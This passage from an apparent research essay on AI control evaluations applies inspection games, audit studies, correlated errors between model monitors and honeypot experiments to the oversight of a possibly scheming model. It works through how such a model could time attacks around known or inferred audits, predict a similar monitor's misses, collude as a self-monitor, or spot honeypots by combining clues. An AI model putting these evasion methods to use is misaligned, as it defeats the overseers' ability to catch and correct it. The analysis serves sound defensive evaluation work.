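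Some of the evidence is weaker. The survey comparison included only 502 firms. A letter that described the public services taxes pay for, and didn't mention audits, raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, so part of the 7% may be a response to any pointed message. In a separate test, the authority told 4,048 high-risk firms that their chance of an audit in the following year was either 25% or 50%. The 50% group is estimated to have paid about 5% more, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

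In Uruguay, telling firms that the audit rate was lower than they expected did not reduce compliance. This is weak reassurance about a scheming model, which may calculate whether an attack is worth the risk. The economic theory that failed for these firms could describe a scheming model better than it describes business owners.

### Random and fixed schedules

Suppose overseers inspect m of n periods, the violator must commit exactly one violation, and an inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period. If the inspection schedule is fixed and the violator knows it, the violator picks a period without an inspection and has no chance of being detected.

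If the overseers instead draw the m periods at random, with every combination equally likely, they catch the violator with probability m/n. With two inspections in ten periods, that probability is 20%. As with a random suspicion threshold, they can reveal how they make the draw as long as they hide the result.

The chance stays at 20% even if the violator sees each inspection once it has happened. At the start of any period, the probability of an inspection is the number of inspections left divided by the number of periods left. If the overseers inspect the first period, the probability for the next one falls to 1/9. If they don't, it rises to 2/9. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

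0.2 × 1/9 + 0.8 × 2/9 = 0.2.

The same holds after every later period, so no rule for when to violate can change the overall chance of being caught. For example, a violator that plans to wait until both inspections have happened will escape unless the last period has an inspection. There is a 20% chance of that, and the violator then has to violate during the inspection because no periods are left.

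Von Stengel studies a closely related game, first analysed by Dresher, in which the violator can count inspections but doesn't have to violate. If being caught ends the game with no further penalty, the inspector's best strategy is this uniform draw.

The result assumes that every period is equally valuable to the violator. Otherwise the violator would choose the most valuable period, and the overseers should inspect that one more often. It also assumes that the violator must decide whether to act before learning whether the current period has an inspection, and that inspections recognise every violation. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of detection falls from 20% to 16%. The number of violations also matters. With two random inspections in ten periods, a violator that continues until the first detection completes 2.7 violations on average, or eight if it knows the schedule.

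### A monitoring calendar published in advance

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long published a calendar for air-quality monitoring. Many sites measure particulate pollution only one day in six, and local governments can look up the dates a year ahead. The agency chose a regular cycle partly because random dates would be more costly to administer. It estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this cycle and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

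Satellites can measure the air on the other five days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution had been above the annual legal standard the month before, and was close to zero when the air had recently been good.

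The gap is hard to explain by anything other than the monitoring calendar. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around sites that followed the same calendar for pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after monitoring ended because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests that somebody had been cutting pollution on those days, not moving it to others. Local governments may have helped, since they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to start a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

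In the textbook game, a violator that knows the schedule avoids every inspection. The response here was far smaller, probably because a city's pollution comes from many sources that are hard to coordinate. A single AI model that can choose when to act wouldn't have that problem. The EPA didn't try random dates, so the study doesn't show what they would have achieved, but more frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs that some places still exploited that schedule.

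### Knowing how many audits are left

In the first version of the inspection game, the violator has to act before time runs out. If the violator can choose not to act, knowing how many inspections remain becomes much more valuable.

Suppose the overseers have one inspection for ten periods and place it at random, and the violator can attack at most once. As before, the violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 19 from a detected one. A violator that can't see inspections faces a 10% chance of inspection in every period, twice the critical rate, so it never attacks. A violator that can see them waits for the inspection and attacks afterwards, so the overseers never catch it. It succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the inspection falls in the last period and the violator does nothing.

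The overseers can reduce this advantage by usually saving the inspection for the last period. Von Stengel's solution for this case assigns a probability of 20/29 to inspecting in the last period and 1/29 to inspecting in each earlier period. The violator then finds a safe opportunity only 31% of the time. In his leadership game, the inspectee obeys the rules while any inspections remain and violates them as soon as the inspections run out.

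A simpler remedy is to stop fixing the number of inspections. If the overseers inspect each period with an independent 10% chance, they still carry out one inspection on average, but the violator can no longer use earlier inspections to predict later ones, and so never has a reason to attack. The disadvantage is that the workload varies. A company that gives each of its 10,000 weekly actions a 5% chance of being audited will do 500 audits on average, but the number will range from about 457 to 543 in 19 weeks out of 20, so it needs spare capacity for busy weeks. If its auditors always stop at 500, a red team that knows the tally can wait until they reach that limit in a busy week and then attack.

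### What a lack of audits reveals

When the overseers keep the audit rate secret, a violator may be able to estimate it from the audits it sees. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, analyses a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is working normally and can audit more by trying harder, or is constrained to a low fixed rate. Each period without an audit makes it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

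In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods, and a functioning inspector that tries hard audits in 80%. The firm initially considers both types equally likely, so it puts the probability of an audit at 41%. The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one. An audit detects a violation 90% of the time, so the critical rate, the audit probability above which the firm expects to lose by violating, is 22%.

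After one period without an audit, the odds that the inspector is constrained rise from 1 to 0.98/0.20, or 4.9. If the firm assumes that a functioning inspector would be trying hard, its expected audit rate falls to 15%, then to 5% after a second period without an audit, even though the inspector's real capacity hasn't changed. An audit at that point would raise the expected rate to 51%, because a constrained inspector rarely manages one.

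A firm may still comply when the expected rate is below 22%, because detection ends the relationship and any chance of later gains. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a long enough run without audits leads the firm to violate even if a functioning inspector is doing all it can. The proof guarantees a violation after 61 periods without audits if the firm values each period half as much as the one before, and after 9,892 if it values each 99% as much. These are upper limits, so violations could begin far sooner.

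Overseers can weaken the effect by improving their worst case. Suppose the constrained inspector audits 15% of the time and the functioning one 67%. The firm still expects a 41% audit rate at the start, but after one period without an audit it expects 30%, which is above the critical rate.

All this requires the violator to notice audits. A firm knows when inspectors have visited, but an AI model may get no sign that a person has read its work, or may not remember earlier tasks. An evaluator who withholds the audit rate should therefore report whether the red team could see which of its actions people audited, just as an evaluator who hides the threshold should report what feedback the red team received.

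### Spreading audits over many targets

Some violations are worth more than others. Audit games account for this in modeling how a defender should divide a limited number of audits among many targets when the attacker knows how likely each target is to be audited.

Suppose an attacker can choose among three targets, worth 4, 2 and 1, and the defender can audit one of them. An audited attack brings the attacker nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender audits each target with probability one-third, the attacker picks the most valuable and expects 4 × 2/3, or 2.67. The defender does better to audit the first target two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time and the third never. The attacker then expects 1.33 from either of the first two and only 1 from the third. Even if the attacker knows these probabilities, it can't expect more than 1.33.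 If it also knew in advance which target the defender would audit, it would attack the more valuable of the other two and expect 2.67.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds the restriction that each auditor can check only some targets, as when a manager may review only their own staff. If nobody in the example above were qualified to audit the first target, the attacker would take 4 every time, however large the total budget. A red team may therefore learn more from knowing which targets the auditors can check than how many audits they do.

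The defender in Blocki and colleagues' game also chooses how severe the punishment is. Greater severity, meaning a higher f in the deterrence formula, reduces the defender's payoff whether or not anybody is caught. Employers who threaten dismissal, for example, have to keep spare staff and may create a fearful workplace. An AI company that withdrew a model after every suspected violation would similarly lose the use of it.

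Overseers whose budget is too small to audit all suspicious requests at the critical rate can concentrate their audits on some requests and warn those requesters that an audit is likely. Suppose the critical rate is 20%, but the budget covers only 10% of suspicious requests. If the overseers audit at random, a violator attacks every time and succeeds 90% of the time. If they instead warn half of the requesters, chosen at random, and use the whole budget on those requests, the audit rate after a warning is 20%, just enough to make the violator withdraw. The violator then attacks only when it gets no warning, so its success rate falls to 50%.

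Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, design such a scheme for hospital staff who open patients' records. Their method recalculates the warning and audit probabilities after every alert, using the remaining budget and the number of alerts still expected. They applied it to more than 10 million real record accesses, which contained over 26,000 alerts, and it consistently gave the auditor a higher expected payoff than methods without warnings. This result is calculated from assumed payoffs and doesn't measure how many real attackers gave up. Warnings may also scare off staff with a good reason to open a record.

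### Deterrence and the catch rate

The usual catch rate doesn't measure deterrence, because evaluators instruct the red team to attack. Telling the red team that people audit 6% of actions at random will not change the share of attacks caught, even if the same announcement would stop a real model from attacking. To measure deterrence, evaluators would have to let the red team decline opportunities to attack, and score each outcome. With a score of 1 for success, −19 for detection and 0 for declining, a red team that maximises its expected score should never attack at a 6% audit rate.

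That result would depend on the evaluators' choice of −19. Nobody knows what a scheming model would gain from an attack or lose by being caught, so a developer that relies on deterrence needs separate evidence on both.

Letting the red team decline to attack also makes the catch rate harder to interpret. Suppose the overseers inspect two of ten periods at random, detection carries no penalty, and the red team sees each inspection after it happens. If the red team has to attack once, the overseers catch it in 20% of runs. If it may decline, it can wait to attack until both inspections are over, and do nothing if the second falls in the last period. The overseers then never catch it, but the attack succeeds in 80% of runs, the same as when it had to attack.

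## What does it change if the red team knows which model does the monitoring?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a red team that knows which model does the monitoring may be able to predict what the monitor will overlook. How well it can predict this depends on how much the evaluator reveals. The evaluator might name only the monitor's family, such as Gemini or Llama, name the exact model and version, or provide a copy of the monitor that the red team can run on any text.

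Monitors that use the same model can flag different things if their instructions differ or if they combine the model's scores differently. An evaluator who names the model should therefore also report whether the red team saw the instructions.

### Three degrees of knowledge

Cryptographers rank attackers by the access they have. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, distinguish three attacks on a cipher. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, it also has the original text of many of them. In a chosen-plaintext attack, it can get any text encrypted and study the result. In all three, the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the secret key, an assumption called Kerckhoffs's principle.

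Telling the red team the monitor's family or exact model is closest to this shared starting point. Giving the red team a copy to query is closest to allowing a chosen-plaintext attack. An evaluator could also choose an intermediate option, such as sharing a record of past work with the monitor's scores, which resembles allowing a known-plaintext attack.

A system that withstands one attack may fail against a stronger one. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) compare three attacks of increasing strength. In the first, a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can encrypt messages of its choice. In the second, it can also get encrypted messages decrypted, but only before it sees the one it wants to read. In the third, it can continue afterwards with any encrypted message except that one. Security against a stronger attack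 implies security against the weaker ones, but they prove that the reverse doesn't hold. Similarly, a 37% catch rate against a red team that knows only the monitor's model family doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate against a red team with a copy of the monitor.

Control evaluations can differ in the same way as the second and third attacks. A red team might be able to query its copy of the monitoring model only while preparing, or also during the task, when it can test the actual work it is about to submit. The evaluator should report which applied and how many queries the red team made.

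If the monitor is a publicly available model, a red team that learns its name and can run it has, in effect, a copy of everything except the monitor's instructions. The red team can test inputs of its choice on that copy, much as anyone with a public encryption key can encrypt messages of their choice. If the monitor is a private model that the red team has never encountered, the name may be almost useless. Two evaluations that both "revealed the monitor's identity" may therefore have given their red teams very different advantages.

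### Why a similar model could be informative

Take the earlier company, whose monitor catches 37% of harmful actions at 100 audits a week, and suppose that a second model would also catch 37%. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both models miss exactly the same actions. If c is the catch rate of each model, the share of the second model's misses that the monitor catches is

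c × (1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the monitor catches only 18.5% of the actions that the second model misses. If the red team had a model that resembles the monitor and attempted only actions it knew that model would miss, it could lower the monitor's catch rate to roughly this level.

Knowing which model is the monitor helps the red team only if some models resemble it more than others. If the misses of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.4, the red team could predict the monitor's misses equally well from any model. A high average correlation therefore weakens oversight even when the monitor's identity is secret.

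### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged across pairs of models. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 13% of the time on the first and 33% on the second.

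Some of this agreement arises because nearly every model tends to choose certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each question's wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining agreement was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for pairs whose writing shared the most patterns, as measured with a compression program, and 0.09 for pairs that shared the fewest. Pairs whose answers were closest in meaning did not fail together noticeably more often than pairs whose answers were furthest apart.

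Monitoring is closer to judging than to answering questions, and models' judgments show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained little of this correlation, because the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty.

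By the formula above, the monitor would catch 31% of the second model's misses if the two models were as different as the least similar pair in Kohli's panel, and 15% if they were as alike as the most similar pair. At the average correlation, it would catch 23%. A red team that knew the monitor's name could use it to find a closer match to the monitor, which could lower the catch rate by several percentage points.

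More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. If o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, the score is

(o − e) / (1 − e).

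For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is 0.42. The full version of the score uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Scores were higher in the more accurate groups.

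Recent frontier models fit this trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Each model made only about 30 errors in 400 comparisons, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.42 to 0.68. On a second dataset, where the models were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was 0.60.

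Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

Models may be less likely to share their most persistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such errors. That overlap could still be above chance if such errors are rare, but it suggests that one model's errors of this kind would poorly predict another's.

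### How much the family and the exact model reveal

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family make more similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, and reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among six frontier models, with a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers.

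Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards differ in a similar way. On the one with 349 models, other things being equal, pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. On the other, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. A red team facing a frontier monitor may therefore find it more useful to know that the monitor is a frontier model than to know who made it.

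The table applies the formula to these correlations, again assuming a 37% catch rate for each model.

| Second model | Correlation with the monitor's errors | Share of its misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the monitor | 0 | 37% |
| Open-weight, with a frontier monitor (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 34% |
| Different family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 24% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 17% |
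| Both frontier, same provider (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both frontier, different providers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 21% |
| Exact copy with identical scores | 1 | 0% |

The 0.07 suggests that a frontier model's mistakes would reveal little about what a weaker, trusted monitor misses. But the calculation is least reliable for this pairing, because a strong and a weak model would not have equal catch rates. A much more capable model may also be able to predict what a weaker one will miss, even if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

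Even if the red team knows the exact model, it may predict the monitor's errors imperfectly without knowing the monitor's instructions. Hossain and colleagues ran five open-weight models with two prompts each. On one dataset, a model's errors under the two prompts were less correlated than the errors of different models, but on another they were more correlated. Small differences in training can also change a model's errors. Two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for their final training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, well below 1.

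A red team that knows the suspicion threshold and can query a copy of the complete monitor doesn't have to rely on a model that only resembles it. Even if randomness in scoring reduced the correlation between the copy's misses and the monitor's to 0.9, the monitor would catch only about 4% of the actions the copy missed.

### Does similarity lower measured safety?

Shared mistakes in answering questions would matter less if models could still recognise those mistakes in another model's work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this by having 37 open-weight models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check their own and each other's solutions. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking worked best between models from different families, less well within a family, and worst when a model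 checked its own answers.

Lu and colleagues compared the meaning of two models' solutions to the same problems. Tieman and Markou measured similarity in meaning on unrelated open-ended prompts and found that it did not predict shared failures. The red team may therefore need to know how the monitor handles the specific kind of work it reviews, and a general impression of how the monitor writes may not help.

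Goel and colleagues found a related bias when nine models judged free-form answers from 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the bias.

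These experiments concern honest mistakes, whereas a scheming model does harm deliberately. If the model and the monitor both think that a flawed piece of code is safe, the flaw may get through, but the model can't have planned it. A red team already knows which of its actions are harmful and needs to predict whether the monitor will notice them. Correlated errors on exam questions are only indirect evidence that it can make that prediction.

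Resembling the monitor is also different from knowing which model it is. If the untrusted model and the monitor have similar blind spots, the catch rate may be low even if the red team doesn't know which model is monitoring. None of these studies measures how much more often a model escapes detection when it is told which monitor will review its work.

An evaluator could test this directly with four conditions that differ only in what the red team is given: no information about the monitor, its model family, the exact model, or a copy to query. The red team should see the monitor's instructions in all four conditions or in none. Small differences would take many attempts to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 24% to 17%, the gap between different and same families in the table, the evaluator would need about 520 independent attempts in each condition.

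### When the monitor is a copy of the untrusted model

If the monitor is a copy of the model it oversees, withholding the monitor's name hides very little. The untrusted model has the same training and abilities as its monitor, so it can use its own judgment of an action to guess the monitor's. It may not know that the monitor is a copy, but it can consider the possibility. It still lacks the monitor's instructions and cannot see how the copy would respond without the context of the task.

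That context can change a model's judgment considerably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models as monitors of their own work. When a model rated its code in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working solution above a failing one. This fell to 92% when it rated the code later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the code and the rating in a single response. In one setting, monitors became five times as likely to approve insecure code.

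This bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. Overseers can therefore avoid much of the problem by running the monitoring copy in a separate conversation. Evaluators should also test monitors on work that the same model has just produced, since Khullar and colleagues found that fixed examples from other sources can make a self-monitor look better than it is.

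The 99% figure also suggests that a copy may not share every blind spot of the model it monitors. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking helped so little in their experiments because some models already check their answers while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check to correct. Qwen3 did this in 96% of its outputs. A scheming model would not remove its own deliberate sabotage, so an honest copy would have more to find.

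But if the original model might be scheming, so might its copy, which could deliberately give harmful work a low suspicion score. Khullar and colleagues distinguish this kind of collusion from the bias they measured, which appears in models that aren't scheming. A control evaluation doesn't test for collusion if the red team replaces only the model doing the work and leaves the copy as an honest monitor, so the red team has to play both models.

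When the monitor is a copy of the untrusted model, a red team of people or a different model lacks the untrusted model's knowledge of the monitor. The evaluators can make up for much of this by giving the red team a copy to query. Otherwise the red team may know less about the monitor than the untrusted model will in deployment, and the measured catch rate may be too high.

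## What does it change if the red team knows how often honeypots are planted?

A red team that knows how often the overseers plant honeypots can work out the chance that a tempting opportunity is real. If it has to attack and can't tell honeypots from real opportunities, this doesn't help, because every choice carries the same risk. Knowing the frequency is useful when the red team can decline to attack or find some evidence of which opportunities are real.

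### Catching and deterring

A scheming model is easier to catch with a honeypot if it thinks honeypots are rare, because it has to believe that the opportunity is probably real before it will act. Overseers who want to deter the model instead need it to think honeypots are common.

Suppose a company plants 40 honeypots for each real opportunity, and a scheming model would attack only if it thought there were fewer than 20. If the model guesses five, it attacks, and its first target has a 98% chance of being a honeypot. If the company announces the true figure, the model behaves, and the company may never learn that it was scheming. A company that could withdraw the model after catching it might prefer to keep the figure secret and accept the 2% risk that the first attack hits a real opportunity.

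If the company plants only five honeypots and the model believes there are 40, secrecy is clearly better. Announcing the true number would give the model a reason to attack, just as announcing a low audit rate would.

### How many honeypots deterrence takes

Let h be the number of honeypots for each real opportunity. A violator that can't tell them apart faces a real one with probability 1/(1 + h). If it gains g from a real opportunity and loses f by taking a honeypot, its expected return from attacking is

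(g − h × f) / (1 + h).

This is negative once h exceeds g/f. If the gain is 20 times the loss, the overseers need more than 20 honeypots for each real opportunity, so more than 95% of opportunities must be fake. The condition is the same as for random audits, with the share of honeypots in place of the audit rate.

Catching a violator takes far fewer honeypots. If honeypots and real opportunities come in random order and the violator attacks every one, it completes an average of 1/h real attacks before it hits a honeypot.

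| Honeypots per real opportunity | Chance that an opportunity is real | Deters a violator whose gain is below | Real attacks before the first honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 (one opportunity in 20 is fake) | 95% | 0.05 times its loss | 19 |
| 1 | 50% | its loss | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 times its loss | 0.25 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 20 times its loss | 0.05 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 times its loss | 0.01 |

Planting four honeypots for every real opportunity would catch most persistent violators before they did any harm, but it would not deter a violator that stands to gain 20 times what it stands to lose. Honeypots, like audits, can catch a violator that has nothing to lose, but they can't deter it.

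Other safeguards reduce the number of honeypots needed for deterrence. If a monitor also stops 37% of real attacks, and the violator loses f each time, the number needed per real opportunity falls from 20 to just over 12. A company whose model meets 50 real opportunities a week would still have to plant more than 600 convincing honeypots, or more than 1,000 without the monitor. If an honest model took 1% of those 1,000 by mistake, the company would have ten false alarms to investigate every week.

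If each batch contains a fixed number of honeypots, a red team that knows the number can safely attack the rest of the batch once it has found them all. A fixed number of audits has the same weakness.

### When the violator can tell them apart

If there are h honeypots for every real opportunity, the odds that an opportunity is real are 1 to h before the violator looks closely. Evidence that is L times more likely if the opportunity is real than if it is a honeypot changes those odds to L to h. L is called the likelihood ratio. With 99 honeypots per real opportunity, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 brings the odds back to even.

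A violator may do better by attacking even when an opportunity is probably a honeypot. If it would gain 20 times as much from a successful attack as it would lose by being caught, attacking is worthwhile whenever the odds that the opportunity is real are above 1 to 20. When honeypots outnumber real opportunities 99 to 1, evidence that favors a real opportunity by a likelihood ratio of five is enough to pass that threshold. To deter the violator, the overseers need h > L × g/f, where h is the ratio of honeypots to real opportunities, L is the likelihood ratio, g is the gain and f is the loss.

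Several weak clues can together provide strong evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent clues multiply. Seven clues that are each twice as likely in a real opportunity as in a honeypot have a combined ratio of 128. A red team that knows the honeypot rate h can calculate how much evidence it needs before attacking, while one that doesn't may attack too early or pass up good opportunities.

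Overseers can weaken a clue by adding it to honeypots or by removing it from real opportunities. Suppose 90% of real opportunities show the clue and only 10% of honeypots do, a likelihood ratio of 9. The ratio falls to 1 if overseers add the clue to more honeypots until 90% show it, or remove it from real opportunities until only 10% do.

*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea, known as two-sided deception, on 48 people who had passed a test of basic security knowledge. Each attacked a simulated network of 40 machines, 20 of which were honeypots. Stealing a file from a real machine earned 100 points, and stealing one from a honeypot lost 100, so under the formula an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would roughly break even. The participants knew the stakes but not the proportion of honeypots.

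One group faced honeypots with their usual, recognisable settings. A second faced honeypots disguised as real machines, and a third faced the same disguised honeypots along with real machines made to look like honeypots. Honeypots received a larger share of the attacks in the second group (p = .04) and the third (p = .0001) than in the first. Here, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the disguises had no effect. The second and third groups did not differ significantly. Data theft from honeypots followed the same pattern, but the evidence was weaker (p = .053).

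The disguises redirected attacks without deterring them. The median participant in every group broke into 12 or 13 machines, and scores did not differ significantly between groups. The third group's network also had a weakness that the experiment didn't test. The two kinds of machine had largely swapped appearances, so an attacker who knew about the swap could have reversed the usual signs to tell them apart. Randomly giving each appearance to half the machines of each kind would prevent this, because a machine's appearance would no longer indicate its kind.

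### Warning professional attackers about decoys

The Tularosa study, a US government experiment with professional red teamers, tested what happens when attackers know a network may contain traps. The traps were decoys, simple fake machines placed among the real ones. The decoys responded to scans almost as real machines would, but every attack on them failed and raised an alert.

The researchers had first run four pilot exercises, about six months apart, with a single team of three experts. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes how they changed what the team knew each time:

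- In the first exercise, the team didn't know about the decoys. These made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks, or about 21 times as many per machine as the real ones. When attacks failed, the experts blamed their own skills or tools.
- In the second, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The experts became more cautious and changed targets, but were no better at spotting decoys.
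- In the third, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled real machines as fake, and never concluded that there weren't any.
- In the fourth, the team received the decoy system's user guide. It avoided detection, but had to use slower and older methods.

The user guide helped the team far more than the warning did. But the pilots had only one team and no control group, and the experts could learn from one exercise to the next.

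*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) covers 123 of the 139 red teamers who took part in the main study. Each spent a day alone attacking a copy of the same network of 50 real machines. The researchers added 50 decoys for about half of the participants. They told about half of those with decoys, and about half of those without, that "There may be deception on the network," which made four groups of 28 to 35 people. On a second day, the participants attacked a similar network under changed conditions to test whether the effects lasted, but Ferguson-Walter was still analysing those results in 2022.

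The table gives averages per participant on the first day. The intrusion alerts are from *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020). A standard detector generated them from the recorded traffic. The p-values compare the two groups that had decoys with the two that didn't.

| Measure | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning | p |
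|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | .011 |
| Detected attacks on real machines with the most common exploit | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | .014 |
| Valuable files copied | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | .055 |
| Intrusion alerts | 550 | 734 | 973 | 1,138 | < .01 |

Participants who faced decoys also sent 25% less data to real machines (p = .022) and typed 17% fewer keystrokes (p = .047). All of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

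Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that combining decoys with a warning affected behaviour most. For example, 53% of participants who had neither decoys nor a warning tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% of those who had both. The paper gives p = .0034 for this difference, though its test statistic corresponds to about .034. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on performance.

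The effect of adding the warning is the difference between the two groups that faced decoys, only one of which was warned. Comparing the group that had decoys and a warning with the group that faced no deception measures the effect of both together.

| Measure | Decoys only | Decoys and warning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys chosen as targets in the main attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 | .004 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert | 20.6 | 11.7 | .035 |
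| Decoy alerts of all kinds | 12,090 | 19,668 | < .0001 |
| Alerts from closer probing of one decoy | 892 | 711 | < .0001 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 | .004 |

The warned participants seem to have gone looking for the deception, which made them easier to detect. They set off more minor alerts but fewer serious ones. The researchers think the warning reduced serious alerts by slowing participants down, not by helping them avoid decoys, because participants kept triggering alerts all day.

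The warning cut the share of attackers caught by honeypots from 73% to 37% if only a login attempt counts as taking one, but if any alert counts, the honeypots caught everyone in both groups. An evaluator who measures honeypots by how often the red team takes them should therefore define what counts as taking one before the test.

Some of these results are less certain than they look. The researchers ran many comparisons and reported only the significant ones, so a few of the results near the 5% level may be due to chance. Adding 50 decoys also doubled the number of machines to search, which would slow down anyone who had only a day.

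### What the participants didn't know

In *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), some participants were warned that deception was possible, but none were told how common it was or what form it took. At the end of the day, participants rated whether there had been deception, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The warning had no statistically significant effect on these ratings, which averaged 3.21 for warned participants and 2.58 for unwarned ones (p = .125). The presence of decoys did have a significant effect, with averages of 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without (p < .001).

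Participants could hardly tell decoys from real machines. Decoys made up half of the network and received 52% of the commands that named a particular machine. Only one expert correctly identified any decoys, but that expert also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

By the formula, telling these participants that half of the machines were fake should not have stopped them from attacking, because no live defenders were watching and hitting a decoy only wasted their time. The study is therefore good evidence that decoys can catch and delay attackers, but it couldn't test how many it takes to deter them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to become less effective if attackers also learn which product the defenders use, where the decoys are and how they are set up, and the pilot with the user guide suggests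 the same.

### From human attackers to AI models

The arithmetic applies to any violator that weighs gains against losses, but the psychological effects may not carry over to AI models. A person who has wasted a morning on fake machines may get frustrated or blame the tools. Nobody has shown that a warning would make a model look for decoys in the same way a person does. The participants also had one day for a job that over half of them said usually takes a week or more, while a model may be able to check many opportunities quickly.

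A model could also lose more than a red teamer does. A red teamer who hits a decoy loses some time, but a developer that catches one copy of a model taking a honeypot might withdraw every copy. If the model's choices took that loss into account, f would be much larger, and fewer honeypots would be needed to deter it.

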